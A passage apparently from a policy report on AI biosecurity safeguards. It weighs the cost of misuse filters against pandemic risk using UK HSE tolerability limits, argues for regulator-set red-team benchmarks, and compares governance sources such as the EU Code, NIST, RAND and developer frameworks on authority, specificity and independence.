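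If identity checks and bans limited the attacker to ten attempts, the second filter would cut the chance of success by about 45 per cent. A developer that had no identity checks and assessed each measure separately could therefore reject the filter, even though the two together would have been worth buying.

The estimated benefit may also be much too low. HSE counts avoiding evacuations and food bans after an accident as a benefit, so avoiding a lockdown would presumably count too. If the outbreak also caused £100 billion of such losses, halving its probability would be worth another £5 million a year. The limit would then be £60 million.

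This risk may also be too high for the developer to weigh against money at all. HSE's 2001 framework proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should be intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended this limit to other sizes of accident by assuming that the permitted chance is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. For 10,000 deaths, the limit is 1 in a million a year. Every row in the table exceeds that limit, even after the filter halves the risk.

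This comparison is only suggestive. HSE designed the limit for industrial sites, and at the time of the withdrawn guidance its policy was not to enforce reductions for purely societal risks. But if a regulator applied a similar limit to AI, the developer would have to reduce the risk much further before release, and the cost of one filter would hardly affect the decision.

A written benchmark would avoid most of these arguments in individual cases. A regulator could specify the skill, time and access of a test team, and the maximum share of its attacks allowed to succeed. Two assessors could then test a filter without first agreeing on the yearly chance of a pandemic. Someone would still have to estimate that chance, but the regulator could do it once, in public, when setting the benchmark. Without a benchmark, each developer makes its own estimate and has a financial reason to prefer a low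 one.

### Comparing authority, specificity and independence

The ratings below apply to each source within its own system and on its own subject. Authority is high where a company needs the document, or something equivalent, to satisfy a legal duty. Specificity is high where the text has numbers or clear tests. Independence is high where developers neither control the text nor have the final say on whether they comply.

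| Source | Authority | Specificity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | High: a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act | Medium: exact on procedure and weight security, open on filters | High: appointed experts wrote it and a public office reviews compliance |
| UK catalogue | Low: a menu with no duty behind it | Low: developers choose practices and thresholds | Medium: government wrote it, but developers judge themselves |
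| NIST and AISI guidance | Medium: voluntary, though some statutes refer to NIST's work | Medium: detailed test methods, no pass marks | Medium: public authors, but developers decide what is enough |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Medium: an international standard with certificates | Low: no required strength for any safeguard | Medium: outside audits, but developers pay and set the criteria |
| RAND's security levels | Low: a research report, though the EU Code borrows from it | High: defined attackers and matching defences | Medium: RAND wrote it with much company advice, and nobody certifies the upper levels |
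| Frontier Model Forum | Low: the Forum cannot compel its members | Low: mostly options and descriptions | Low: developers fund and govern it |
| Developers' frameworks | Medium: California can fine a large developer for breaking its own | Medium: a few testable promises among vague thresholds | Low: developers write them and judge compliance |
| Civil-society and university guidance | Low: no official body requires it | Low: a few exact steps, but "adequate" safeguards | Medium: mixed or academic authors, but developers judge themselves |
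| International AI Safety Report | Medium: official backing, but nothing to comply with | Low: describes methods without setting levels | High: its writers could overrule companies and governments |
| Chinese documents | High for the chatbot standard, low for the rest | High for chatbot content, low for weapons | Medium: officials review filings, but developers help draft and assess themselves |

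No source rates high on all three, but the table does not support a simple trade-off in which a document gains authority only by becoming vaguer, or becomes precise only with the developers' help. The Frontier Model Forum's documents rate low on everything, so their lack of authority has not made them more precise. The Chinese chatbot standard has both authority and exact numbers. Ten sources rated by judgement cannot, however, establish a correlation.

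A provision's subject explains its specificity better than the document's authority does. The precise provisions concern things that people can count or describe in advance, such as unacceptable answers in a sample, days before a report is due, or an attacker's budget. Precision is much rarer for biological filters, whose strength depends on how inventive and persistent the attackers are. For example, the EU Code has the same authority throughout, but its appendix on weight security is far more exact than its provision on filters.

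Precision and independence are somewhat in tension, because developers know the most about how people attack their models. Anthropic makes the firmest promise about biological filters and also decides whether it has kept that promise. RAND dealt with a similar problem by interviewing company staff and writing the levels itself.

RAND's work also shows how a precise document can gain authority without losing its precision. RAND had no power over developers, but companies that signed the EU Code must now defend their models against a type of attacker that RAND defined.
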